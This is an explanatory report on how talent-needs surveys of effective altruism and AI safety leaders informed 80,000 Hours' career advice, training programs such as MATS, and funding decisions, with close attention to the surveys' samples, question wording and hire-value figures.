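# How talent-needs surveys shaped AI safety career advice, training programs and grants

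## What are talent-needs surveys, and how can an answer become a hire?

A talent-needs survey is a questionnaire or series of interviews in which organisation leaders, hiring managers or funders name the skills and roles they lack. Since 2016 several groups have run such surveys in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and in AI safety, the field that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The two share many people and much of their funding. Career advisers, training programs and grantmakers all read the results, but it is harder to establish how far they act on them.

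Some vocabulary came with the surveys. From 2015, the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote about "talent gaps", meaning shortages of suitable people rather than money. By April 2019 it had decided that the phrase was confusing, and it added notes to its older surveys advising readers to think about specific skills instead. A bottleneck is the resource whose shortage most limits what an organisation or field can do. Field-building means bringing people into a field, training them, or connecting and supporting them once they are there.

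### The organisations

80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do a lot of good, through articles, a podcast, one-to-one calls and a job board. It ran the earliest of the surveys, and for some years it published a list of "priority paths", the careers it most recommended. Its newsletter had about 150,000 subscribers by 2021 (80,000 Hours, *Is effective altruism growing?*, 2021).

Most of the talent-needs surveys went to people invited to a yearly meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which also runs conferences and an online forum. The meeting is for a few dozen of the movement's core members, including heads of organisations and major donors. According to the online forum's entry *Leaders Forum*, the meeting is meant to improve coordination. A virtual Coordination Forum replaced it in 2020, and by 2023 the event was called the Meta Coordination Forum.

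MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) runs a paid, time-limited fellowship in which newcomers do AI safety research under a mentor, often as a route to a job. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder in this report. 80,000 Hours estimated that the movement was giving away about $420 million a year at the start of 2020, some 60% of it through Open Philanthropy.

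### Who asked whom

80,000 Hours chose respondents for its early surveys from across effective altruism. In August 2016 it asked 16 organisations which roles they were looking to fill. Its *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) lists the organisations, which include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety; GiveWell, which recommends global health charities; and Animal Charity Evaluators. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) explains that the next survey, a year later, aimed to include every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who strongly identified with the movement. That rule excluded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, an obvious employer of AI safety researchers.

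The sample for 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) included the center, DeepMind and OpenAI, with one respondent each. But only five of the 37 respondents worked at organisations devoted mainly to AI, and machine learning expertise was one of 23 skills listed. This weighting was unsurprising at the time, since work on AI risk received about 10% of the movement's funding in 2019, according to estimates in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021).

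That year the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours again asked the Leaders Forum's invitees the 2018 question about skills. Attendees of the 2020 forum also answered a survey, but nobody officially released the results. 80,000 Hours summarised one part of them, on how resources should ideally be divided between causes. AI's ideal share was 28%, compared with an estimated 13% at the time. The summary contains no ranking of skills and no sample size.

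By 2023 people wanted to survey AI safety as a field in its own right. Justen, Base and Li, three staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote to 54 AI safety experts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and elsewhere, and 19 replied. Most respondents thought organisations with the effective altruism brand should generally drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. If the field was to recruit well beyond the movement, a poll of the movement's leaders would miss many of its employers. MATS had a narrower reason for asking, because it trains researchers and needs to know what research teams want. Its staff interviewed 31 people in the field for a 2024 study and 23 more in late 2025.

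The change was not complete. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, it asked which skills would be most valuable to recruit "across the EA movement", so the resulting ranking covers animal welfare and global health as well as AI.

| Date | Who asked | Who answered | First need, own organisation | First need, movement or field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
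| August 2016 | 80,000 Hours | 16 organisations | Generalist researchers (10 of 16) | No ranking |
| August 2017 | 80,000 Hours | 38 people, mostly at the Leaders Forum | Good judgement; generalist researchers (20 each) | Government and policy experts (23) |
| June 2018 | 80,000 Hours | 37 people, mostly at the Leaders Forum | Operations; management (20 each) | Government and policy experts (23) |
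| July 2019 | Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours | 33 of 56 Leaders Forum invitees | Generalist researchers | Government and policy experts |
| 2020 | Coordination Forum survey, summarised by 80,000 Hours | Number unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| 2023 | Justen and colleagues | 19 of 54 AI safety experts | Not asked | Information security experts |
| 2024 | Rethink Priorities | 25 forum attendees, plus 7 people from other organisations | Not asked | Leadership and strategy (6.8 out of 7) |
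| 2024 and late 2025 | MATS | 31 and 23 interviewees in AI safety | In 2024, fast experimenters ("Iterators") for most kinds of team | Not asked |

Operations, in this setting, means the work that keeps an organisation running, such as finance, hiring, events and offices.

For three years in a row, leaders ranked government and policy experts as the movement's greatest need but put something else first for their own organisations. 80,000 Hours also published combined totals, in which good judgement ranked first in 2017 and operations in 2018. A reader who saw only those totals could easily miss the difference between the two rankings.

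The later rankings also come from different questions. In the two surveys from 2017 to 2019 whose full wording survives, respondents chose up to six kinds of talent they would need more of over five years. Justen and colleagues asked which groups should receive more outreach about AI safety, and told respondents to allow for how hard each group is to reach. Rethink Priorities asked people to score each skill from 1 to 7. A skill's rise or fall between 2019 and 2024 may therefore result from differences between the questionnaires.

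The samples also aren't independent. The Centre for Effective Altruism notes that its 2019 respondents overlapped substantially with those of 2018 (it counts 38 respondents in 2018, not 37). Many people skipped questions, and in 2018 the average question got 25 answers. Respondents at the 2024 forum had 30 minutes to complete a form that included estimating the dollar value of a marginal hire, and several said they might have answered differently with more time.

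Another complaint after each of the early surveys was that the invitees did not represent the wider movement. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied in *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core* that the invitees' views on causes roughly matched those of the most engaged one or two thousand members. A commenter objected that people who disagreed with the leaders might have drifted away. For hiring, it matters more whether the respondents represent employers. The 2023 survey's organisers are the most candid about this, describing the results as the views of experts whom experienced staff at the Centre happen to know well.

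### From an answer to a hire

A survey answer leads to a hire through several steps, taken by different people, and any step can fail even if the others succeed. A leader names a need. An adviser or a training program repeats it, and some of the people who hear it retrain. Funders pay for the training and later for the salaries. Organisations open posts and eventually hire someone.

In 2018, 23 respondents said that the movement needed more government and policy experts, but only seven said that their own organisation did. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether the respondents meant jobs in government, policy work at outside organisations, or work at organisations yet to be founded. Such an answer may be a sound judgement, but it doesn't mean that a job is open, and the respondent may have no say over the jobs in question.

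Survey answers take time to publish, and needs can change meanwhile. The 2016 answers were more than six months old when 80,000 Hours published them. In that survey, seven of the 16 organisations wanted web developers. In August 2017, eight of 38 respondents still wanted them for their own organisation, but none listed them among the movement's needs. 80,000 Hours warned that the demand could return as quickly as it had faded.

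Retraining can fix a shortage only if someone can teach what is missing. An upskilling program, meaning a course or bootcamp in skills for later work in a field, can teach machine learning. It is less clear how one could teach good calibration, wide knowledge and an ability to work out what is important, which together were the most popular answer in 2017. 80,000 Hours itself called such descriptions "frustratingly vague", and suggested a quantitative degree, a book on forecasting, prediction tournaments and spending time with careful thinkers. These suggestions are sensible enough, but people who followed them would not know when they had developed the qualities the leaders wanted.

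Funding can also change while someone is training. 80,000 Hours estimated in July 2021 that about $46 billion was committed to effective altruism, of which $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It cautioned that the value of FTX could easily fall by 80%. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Someone who read the estimate and began a one-year master's degree in autumn 2021 would have graduated shortly before a third of the estimated funds disappeared.

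Money alone does not create posts either, because an organisation can hire, supervise and make good use of only so many new people in a given period. This limit is called its absorption capacity. When the Centre for Effective Altruism asked leaders in 2019 to name constraints other than funding and talent, they mentioned management and onboarding far more often than anything else. One wrote that the organisation could take on more researchers if it could supervise them better. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd suggested that the movement by then lacked the means to find, vet, train and manage people more than it lacked interested people.

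The following year, 80,000 Hours counted about 40 supporting roles, such as research assistants and operations specialists, posted on its job board over two months in its top recommended problem areas. That makes perhaps 240 a year. It estimated that about 1,000 committed members of the movement were early in their careers and looking for this kind of work, or roughly four people for each post. Both figures are guesses, and they cover the whole movement rather than AI safety alone. The explanation offered for the shortage of posts was that only people in leadership positions can create junior roles, and there were too few leaders.

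Finally, someone who acquires the skills a survey named can still lose the job to someone who lacks them, because the employer may choose on other grounds. In 2018, leaders said that general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement most often decided whom they hired. 80,000 Hours, which had just asked them what skills they lacked, was surprised at how little weight they gave to specific skills.

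A hire at the end of the chain does not show that the survey caused it. The counterfactual effect of advice, training or a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. That difference is small if the same person would have applied anyway, or if an equally good one would have taken the post.

### Three grades of evidence for influence

A decision can cite a survey, follow it in time, or merely agree with it. People tend to run these together.

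An adviser, program or grantmaker cites a survey when it names the survey as a reason for a decision. Such citations are usually the best available evidence that a survey influenced a decision, but they vary in strength. In 2018, 80,000 Hours wrote that survey answers "help to inform our recommendations" about careers. This is a loose citation because it doesn't identify a recommendation that the answers changed. A statement that a program changed its plans after reading the answers would be much stronger evidence.

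When a decision follows a survey without mentioning it, the dates show only that the survey could have influenced the decision. Influence can also run the other way, from career advisers to the people surveyed. Before 80,000 Hours wrote up the 2018 results, in which operations came top, it had published an article calling operations management one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks, so some of the leaders surveyed may have been repeating its view.

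Agreement between survey results and a later decision is even weaker evidence of influence, especially when the decision-makers also answered the survey. Of the 33 people who answered in 2019, six worked at Open Philanthropy, the main funder; three at 80,000 Hours, the main careers adviser; and three at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the meeting. Together they made up more than a third of respondents. If Open Philanthropy then made a grant that fitted the results, its staff may have been acting on what they already believed when they filled in the form, and could have made the same grant without the survey.

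## How has 80,000 Hours used leaders' answers in its career advice?

80,000 Hours reached its main conclusion a year before it ran a survey. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), it argued that members of the effective altruism community focused too much on shortages of money and too little on shortages of people. It suspected that, as a result, too many of them planned to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income.

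80,000 Hours defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding one paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than adding the worker's salary in cash. It said organisations can't always end a shortage by raising salaries because some skills take years to learn, so higher pay produces no extra AI safety researchers within a year. It also argued, more tentatively, that funders find research hard to monitor, so once they have hired everyone who shares their aims, they must either pay much more for oversight or stop funding such work.

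The evidence in 2015 was mostly anecdotal. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it judged enough to cover the remaining good proposals. 80,000 Hours knew of other donors who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few. It also drew on a small forerunner of the later surveys. Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston had asked 15 leaders what their organisations lacked, and recurring answers included AI safety researchers, people who knew the policy world, and executives who could run a team.

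80,000 Hours allowed for exceptions where a cause was short of money rather than people. Charities that promoted veganism had plenty of keen volunteers but no money to employ them, and programs that give cash to very poor people could absorb far more donations than they received. For other causes, it suggested asking leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires, and it did this itself over the next three years.

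### Putting numbers on the argument

In the August 2016 survey, 12 organisations reported the donation that would have made them indifferent between hiring their most recent recruit and not hiring anyone. The average was $505,000 and the median $307,000. 80,000 Hours turned the average into a rule of thumb that someone as skilled as these recruits should earn to give only if they could donate more than $500,000 over the few years they would otherwise spend in the job.

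In March 2017, the month it published the results, 80,000 Hours added a correction because the question had not specified whether the donation was one-time or annual. If leaders had meant an annual sum, the break-even point for a typical four-year stay was about $2 million, four times the figure for a one-time donation.

In the same survey, the organisations averaged 2.1 on a scale from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of funding), yet their managers spent about 12% of their time on fundraising and only 9% on hiring. 80,000 Hours pointed out this tension with the talent-gap argument, and suggested that suitable candidates might not exist or that organisations might be putting too little effort into finding them.

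From 2017, 80,000 Hours asked organisations to rate separately how constrained they were by talent and by funding, on scales from 0 to 4. It reported scores of 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding in 2018, up from 2.6 and 1.1 a year earlier. It took the 2018 scores as confirmation that most organisations were still shorter of people than of money. That is a fair reading, although the funding score had risen by twice as much as the talent score. Many organisations said that neither constraint was severe. 80,000 Hours thought that these organisations might have reached the size they wanted, or might lack something else, such as managers' time.

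A third measure gave a milder result. 80,000 Hours asked in 2017 how much more good each organisation could do over three years with twice the funding, and how much more with twice as good a pool of applicants. The median answers from 18 people were 28% and 40%. That is a real difference in favour of talent, but on their own these numbers suggest that money still mattered.

As with policy expertise, more leaders in 2018 said the movement needed people with machine learning or AI expertise (19 of the 37 respondents) than wanted them for their own organisation (11). The counts for founders and entrepreneurs were 14 and nine. More leaders wanted generalist researchers for their own organisation (19) than thought the movement needed more of them (14).

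The list of what the surveyed organisations want for themselves suits someone who hopes to work at one of them next year. The list of the movement's needs may suit someone choosing a PhD, but it is a forecast, partly about employers who were not surveyed. 80,000 Hours concluded that the greatest needs were operations, management, generalist research, policy expertise and AI expertise, which are the top five when the two lists are added together. Generalist research is not in the top five on the movement's list alone.

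80,000 Hours also inferred that the needs were stable, since the answers had changed little in a year, and that skills in these areas could therefore be valuable in the long run. This was optimistic, because the two surveys were ten months apart and 80,000 Hours had emailed the 2017 participants to fill gaps in the 2018 sample. Similar answers from an overlapping group show that those people had not changed their minds, but they are weak evidence of what employers would want once a reader had finished a degree.

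### What is a recent hire worth?

For its 2017 and 2018 surveys, 80,000 Hours rewrote its question about money. It asked leaders how much money would compensate them if a typical recent hire, senior or junior, could not work for them or anyone else for three years. Typical senior posts were chief executive and director of research, and junior ones included research assistant and events organiser.

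| Hire | 2017 median | 2017 average | 2018 median | 2018 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1.0 million | $7.6 million | $3.0 million | $7.4 million |
| Junior | $0.25 million | $1.2 million | $0.45 million | $1.05 million |

The averages are far above the medians because a few leaders named enormous sums. One answer in 2017 shows how much this matters. Twenty-four people valued a senior hire, so an average of $7.6 million implies a total of about $182 million. When 80,000 Hours left out a single outlier, the average fell to $3.6 million, which over 23 answers makes about $83 million. The leader it left out must have named roughly $100 million, more than the other 23 combined. (The 2018 write-up, which supplies the count of 24, gives the 2017 average as $8.2 million, and that would make the outlier larger still.)

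80,000 Hours confirmed that the unusually high answer was intentional, and published the average with and without it. Other answers were also high, and the average without the outlier was still more than three times the median. Readers could draw different career advice from the average and the median. Spread over three years, the 2017 average for a junior hire comes to $400,000 a year and the median to about $83,000. A software engineer who could donate $150,000 a year should take the junior job instead of donating if they go by the average, but keep donating if they go by the median.

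80,000 Hours used leaders' answers to compare direct work with earning to give. In 2017, it wrote that the figures suggested many staff were having much more impact than they could by earning to give. In 2018, it said much the same of anyone without outstanding earning ability. Both times, it said the conclusion applied best to people who already had a job offer, fitted the role unusually well, would need little training and could not earn a very large amount elsewhere.

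80,000 Hours also described the 2018 answers as very similar to the 2017 ones, although the senior median had tripled. Some respondents had probably read the earlier results, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that this might have influenced them. If it did, the second survey was a weaker check on the first than it appeared.

A more basic problem was that leaders had put a value on people they already employed. Readers of the movement's online forum pointed out that the same organisations were hiring slowly and turning away applicants who looked qualified. In an October 2018 reply, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, 80,000 Hours explained that an organisation has already found and trained its existing employees, and their colleagues have had months to learn to trust them. It has yet to do this with its next recruit, who may not work out.

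80,000 Hours returned to the subject in May 2019, using an invented example in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* In it, each new employee takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time a year, and three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. After subtracting the manager's time, the organisation gains $50,000 from the first, $10,000 from the second and nothing from the third. The best candidate's work is worth only 36% more than the runner-up's, but the organisation gains five times as much from hiring them. A leader could therefore truthfully put a very high value on the last person hired and still have no reason to hire the next applicant.

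The figures may also reflect how easily an organisation can raise money more than how much it values its staff. An organisation that can raise funds whenever it likes has little use for another donation, so its leader will ask for a huge sum before agreeing to lose anyone. That is a reason to donate to someone who needs the money more, rather than to stop earning to give.

One commenter on the October 2018 post argued that if new staff are as expensive to find, train and supervise as 80,000 Hours said in its defence, this favours earning to give, since a donation imposes none of those costs. The person who had written the survey question replied that the costs cancel out if the donation pays for new staff, who also need finding and training. The commenter doubted that extra money mostly went on new staff, and mentioned higher salaries, advertising and grants to other groups. The commenter's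 argument seems stronger, because 80,000 Hours itself said hiring was slow because organisations could take on only a limited number of people a year. If so, more money would not have produced many more hires.

The person who wrote the question conceded in the same discussion that its framing was "probably a mistake". By May 2019, 80,000 Hours was recommending against relying on the numbers when making career decisions. It advised readers to consider how much good an organisation does, how well they would fit the role and what they would learn there. It also pointed out that the roughly 20 organisations involved had perhaps 20 to 40 openings a year in total, and that fewer than one application in ten succeeded. Even an accurate figure would therefore have been useful to very few of its readers.

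### From the results to a recommendation

In notes to its December 2018 annual review, 80,000 Hours explained how its parts fitted together. It first chose the global problems it considered most pressing, then picked priority paths within them. In 2018 these included AI policy, AI safety research, operations management and global priorities research (the study of which problems matter most). Articles and podcasts told readers about the paths, and the job board listed vacancies. Advisers helped promising readers choose a direction and introduced them to people in the field. Headhunters looked for candidates for particular posts.

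The list of priority paths affected much of 80,000 Hours' work, including whom it advised and how it scored its own results. The organisation wanted to concentrate its one-to-one advice on roughly the top fifth of applicants, chosen partly by their chances of entering a priority path. A reader who moved into a promising job on one of these paths, largely because of 80,000 Hours, typically counted for 100 points, while a reader with about a one-in-ten chance of getting there counted for ten.

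Leaders' answers informed 80,000 Hours' advice, but it is unclear how far they determined its list of priority paths. The 2018 survey looks more like a check on choices that 80,000 Hours had already made. It asked leaders how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add a person who could get a job on one of several priority paths. Median answers from the 18 people who responded ranged from $950,000 for a biosecurity policy researcher to $2.5 million for an AI safety researcher. 80,000 Hours concluded that the results "seem consistent with our view" that readers should try to enter the priority paths. It had not asked for the value of any career outside the list, so the answers could not show that the listed careers were better than others.

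At the 2017 meeting, 22 attendees answered a question about where the movement most often lost potential. They thought it reached enough new people, and that the difficulty was getting interested people into high-impact work and then helping them achieve more. 80,000 Hours wrote that it had shifted its material in this direction "because we agree with this view". But it also wrote in the 2017 article that it had made the shift over the previous year, so the change must have started before anyone filled in the questionnaire. The survey may have encouraged 80,000 Hours to continue, but it cannot have been the original reason. By 2021 the organisation was warning that the supply of moderately interested people would run out unless outreach to new people picked up again.

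During 2018, 80,000 Hours raised the standard a reader had to meet before it recommended technical AI research, and it recorded fewer moves into that path as a result. Yet the number of leaders who thought the movement needed more machine learning and AI expertise rose from 14 in 2017 to 19 in 2018. The survey alone would have suggested more encouraging advice, but the higher standard is consistent with it if the leaders wanted a few exceptional researchers.

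Besides leaders' answers, 80,000 Hours used its own research on problems and careers, and it learned from the people it advised which questions needed answering. It often asked specialists to help score career changes. When a reader began work in AI safety, for instance, it would ask a couple of researchers in the field to guess how much that person might achieve. The opinions of people in the field therefore informed both its choice of paths and its judgement of whether the advice had worked.

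80,000 Hours also used the survey results to direct readers to jobs. At the top and bottom of the 2017 and 2018 results, it invited readers to speak to it one-to-one, saying that it knew the leaders of all the organisations and their current openings, and it linked to the job board. Readers could go from the survey results to a vacancy without seeing the list of priority paths.

80,000 Hours was already matching people to perceived talent gaps before the larger surveys existed. In its December 2016 annual review, it named a shortage of people for effective altruist organisations and global priorities research. It reported that nine people whose plans it had influenced took such jobs that year. By its own estimate, they probably would not have done so otherwise.

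### New estimates after 2019

In 2019 80,000 Hours added notes to its old pages, recommending that readers think about specific skills and warning that the hire values in the 2018 results could not reliably guide job seekers, funders or employers. It has since come to organise much of its material by skill. Staff tag each vacancy on the job board with one or more skills, such as research, policy or information security, and in mid-2024 they separated strategy from operations.

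In August 2021, 80,000 Hours added another note to the 2015 article, pointing to an update on the balance between money and people. The update gave rough estimates by Benjamin Todd, who said they were mostly off the top of his head. He illustrated the balance with partly made-up numbers. In his example, the movement had $10 billion and 2,500 people in 2015, and its donors employed 30% of those people at $100,000 each. The salaries would cost $75 million a year, while the money could yield $200 million a year indefinitely, leaving $125 million a year unused. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, the unused income would be $775 million a year.

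Todd concluded that the movement most needed researchers with ideas for large projects, people able to run those projects, and grantmakers able to assess them. He also thought earning to give had become less valuable for most people. The conclusion did not depend on FTX alone, since removing the FTX founders' $16.5 billion from the example, with everything else unchanged, would still leave about $445 million a year unused.

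In the update, Todd also estimated that finding one more suitable person for a leading role was typically as good as finding an extra donor who would give at least $3 million a year. For supporting roles, the figure was between $400,000 and $4 million a year. The 2018 medians, spread over three years, come to $1 million and $150,000 a year. The questions differ, because Todd was comparing an additional person with an additional donor. But two years after telling readers not to rely on such numbers, 80,000 Hours gave them higher ones based on one person's judgement. Todd used them to suggest that even a 10% chance of succeeding in a leading role could be worth several hundred thousand dollars a year or more.

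In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed the Meta Coordination Forum with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, and asked a better question. Leaders said how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first. The average was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. To leave the post empty, they wanted an average of $272,222 and $1.45 million respectively. Hiring the first choice rather than the second therefore added only about a third of the value of filling the post. This gap is much closer to the difference an applicant would make by taking the job.

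It is also about a sixteenth of the 2018 average for a senior hire. Rethink Priorities attributed the drop to the wording. The earlier surveys had asked about losing an existing employee for three years, assumed that nobody else could use that person, and made no allowance for a replacement. The newer answers span two or three orders of magnitude, and several respondents found the questions hard to understand. The survey's funder had also warned in advance that readers might defer to the results without asking whether they applied to their own situation.

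The 2024 leaders gave their highest scores to leadership, management, policy expertise and media work, and rated most technical skills lower. Philosophical training came last, with 3.0 out of 7. The comparison with the 2023 forum is of limited use because it covers opinions about AI safety. The only clear change was that leaders had become less willing to promote AI safety ideas above the movement's other ideas, and Rethink Priorities warned that the two forums had invited different people.

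In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its active effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, although the leaders surveyed in 2024 had wanted on average only 26.8% of the movement's resources to go to AI. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a movement can divide its resources while one of its members specialises. 80,000 Hours did not appeal to the leaders' views, but argued that AGI might arrive within a decade, that there was still time to influence laws and norms, and that it lacked the staff to cover AI properly alongside everything else.

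The decision changed which shortages 80,000 Hours' readers would hear about. The organisation committed to identifying gaps in AI work, expanding its headhunting and drawing more attention to important AI vacancies. It would keep its old articles on other subjects, but it set a higher standard for listing jobs outside AI. It also planned to do little or no new research into careers outside AI, so it would be unlikely to investigate if a global health charity reported that it could not find managers.

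### What the current recommendations rest on

Most of 80,000 Hours' specific advice on what AI safety employers lack is in four newer pages. *Survey results* (2025) reports on a questionnaire that Todd and a colleague sent to leaders of AI safety organisations. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) promotes research management, executive posts and support work. *AI safety fieldbuilding* (spring 2026) argues for field-building as a career. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career review, covers senior managers and operations staff. The evidence 80,000 Hours cites varies a good deal between these pages.

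| Recommendation | Survey | Interviews | Hiring data | Authors' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on AI (April 2025) | None cited | None cited | None cited | How soon AGI may come, and how much 80,000 Hours can do about it |
| Acquire skills that employers struggle to find (September 2025) | Its own, of 38 leaders | None cited | None cited as evidence | Which answers to pass on |
| Consider overlooked roles (January 2026) | None cited | Ryan Kidd of MATS, and unnamed leaders | None cited | That the views agree |
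| Go into field-building (spring 2026) | One, on what brought people into the field | Leaders across the field | Estimated fellowship places; reports of applicant numbers | How many careers a course makes possible |
| Become a senior manager or operations lead (2026) | Two, of AI safety employers | Experts in the field | Volume of vacancies; one employer's growth plan | How much new funding will arrive |

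The career review draws most clearly on talent-needs surveys. It cites one survey by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, and says that in both, the hardest posts to fill were in senior management and operations. It doesn't name the grantmaker or give counts, so readers can't tell how wide the margin was. In the interviews, one expert said good program managers were much harder to recruit than researchers because fewer people want the job. One nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

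The 2025 questionnaire found a similar shortage of chiefs of staff, who take on some of a chief executive's work. It also found shortages of people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Respondents suggested several ways to learn, most often courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. 80,000 Hours told readers they did not need ten years of experience, and that one to three years could be enough for some posts. Four months later it was asking for more mid-career professionals, and for people who had managed and expanded teams of 30 or more.

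An experienced manager from another industry might read that managers are scarce, apply, and be confused to lose the job to a younger person who already works there. The career review partly explains why this happens. Employers want people who combine management experience with knowledge of AI safety and good strategic judgement. Few applicants have all three, so many organisations have promoted their own junior staff. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy.

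80,000 Hours relied on a conversation with Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, for its January 2026 advice, and said that his views matched what it was hearing from other leaders. Kidd is well placed to know, but he runs a fellowship, and fellowships also need research managers to support their participants, so he will feel a shortage of them more than most. 80,000 Hours did not say how many other leaders it had asked or what it had asked them, which makes their agreement less persuasive.

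80,000 Hours uses its widest mix of evidence to argue for field-building. It cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, more than 60% of whom named a specific field-building project among the most important factors that had influenced them. This supports the view that field-building works, but it does not show that employers are short of field-builders. As evidence of a shortage, 80,000 Hours offers its conversations with leaders and some figures on supply. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 and only about 300 people for other work.

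The most telling example comes from IAPS, a research organisation that runs a three-month policy fellowship. One round of the fellowship drew thousands of applications, but only a few qualified people applied when IAPS advertised for someone to help run it. This is direct evidence of a shortage, although from a single vacancy.

80,000 Hours' estimate of the benefit is much less secure. BlueDot has taught more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot, with a staff of seven, is responsible for roughly 100 careers. But the 10% is an assumption, and at 2% the result would be 20 careers. 80,000 Hours is also recommending its own line of work, since it lists itself among the field-building organisations.

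Job postings offer a partial check on what leaders say. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), by a participant in the Astra Fellowship, covers three years of AI safety and security postings from the 80,000 Hours job board. Research was the most common skill, appearing in 43% of postings, while management appeared in 14%. Among 349 leadership posts, however, management appeared in 52% and research in under 9%. Information security appeared in almost half of the postings from large AI companies, though 80,000 Hours' recent lists of hard-to-find people hardly mention it.

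These numbers don't contradict the surveys, because they show how many jobs employers advertised, whereas leaders were describing which jobs they could not fill. Employers could advertise a thousand research posts and fill them all easily. 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs to list, and its listings leave out jobs that organisations fill privately, which probably include many of the senior ones. Relating the job listings to the survey answers would require data on how long each post stayed open and how many suitable people applied.

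In a job advertisement in the summer of 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) said the biggest constraint on its headhunting was the range and quality of its information on candidates. About half of the people employers eventually hired in its searches had never been in its database.

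## Did publicising a shortage of operations staff end it?

In August 2017, 10 of the 38 leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours said their own organisation would need more operations staff, and 13 said the movement would. Twice as many leaders said their own organisation would need generalist researchers, while administrators and experts in mathematics and statistics tied with operations. 80,000 Hours then published an article telling its readers that the movement was badly short of operations staff. In the next survey, taken mostly in June 2018, 20 leaders said their own organisation would need operations staff and 21 said the movement would, giving operations the highest combined total of any skill.

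### The 2018 article

Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda wrote the article, *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, in March 2018. The EA Forum, the movement's online forum, adopted its definition of operations as the roles that let everyone else in an organisation concentrate on their core tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, a revised version of the article, keeps its argument.

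The 2017 survey gave the title only modest support. 80,000 Hours ranked the answers by what leaders wanted for their own organisations, leaving out those that weren't types of job, such as good calibration. Operations came third in that ranking and administration fourth. Counting administration as operations work brings the total to 20 votes, although some leaders may have ticked both.

Leaders had also put high values on their recent hires, but the survey had not asked about operations staff separately, so 80,000 Hours consulted two managers. Kyle Scott of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative valued a good junior operations hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, valued an excellent hire near the high end of the survey's figures. He said a typical project manager there raised about $1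 million a year in grants. Both men hired and managed operations staff, so they knew the work well but also had reason to think highly of it.

80,000 Hours gave several reasons for the shortage. Colleagues tend to notice operations work only when it goes wrong. The movement attracted philosophers and software engineers more readily than people who like building systems such as payroll. An organisation needs more of these systems with 30 people than with five, and new funding was pushing many groups towards the larger size. University centres also had fixed pay scales, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said that a good project manager could earn more in business.

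Employers had also limited their own pool of candidates. 80,000 Hours thought that almost all operations staff should share the movement's aims and ways of thinking, because they make judgement calls about money and legal risk, and because less committed people were more likely to leave. It made exceptions for some accounting and legal work, and noted that GiveWell regularly hired people who were less attached to the movement. Some of its interviewees thought sharing the movement's outlook was less important. Employers can ease a shortage of committed operations staff just by relaxing this requirement.

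### Did the need grow, or did the article change the answers?

80,000 Hours wrote that the high demand in the 2018 survey was consistent with its article. But the leaders had about three months to read the article before they answered. They could also have heard a podcast episode on the same theme, *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission*, which 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* dates to 22 June. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the answers about the value of a hire might have been primed, but it did not raise this possibility for the answers about operations.

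The article and the survey also drew on some of the same organisations. 80,000 Hours had taken advice from 12 people who had worked in operations, and five of the organisations they came from supplied 10 of the survey's 37 respondents. One adviser, Tara Mac Aulay, had risen from head of operations to chief executive at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosts the Leaders Forum. The survey was therefore a poor independent check on the article, whichever influenced the other.

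The detailed counts help a little.

| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Movement, 2017 | Movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 20 | 13 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Administrators, assistants and office managers | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| All skills added together | 162 | 183 | 150 | 178 |

Leaders ticked more boxes in 2018, but only 13% more for their own organisations and 19% more for the movement, so this explains little of the rise in operations. Operations rose more in their answers about their own organisations than in those about the movement. One might expect the opposite if they had simply taken their view from the article, since they knew the movement's needs less well than their own vacancies. Management also rose in the answers about their own organisations, as it would if many of these organisations were outgrowing improvised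 arrangements.

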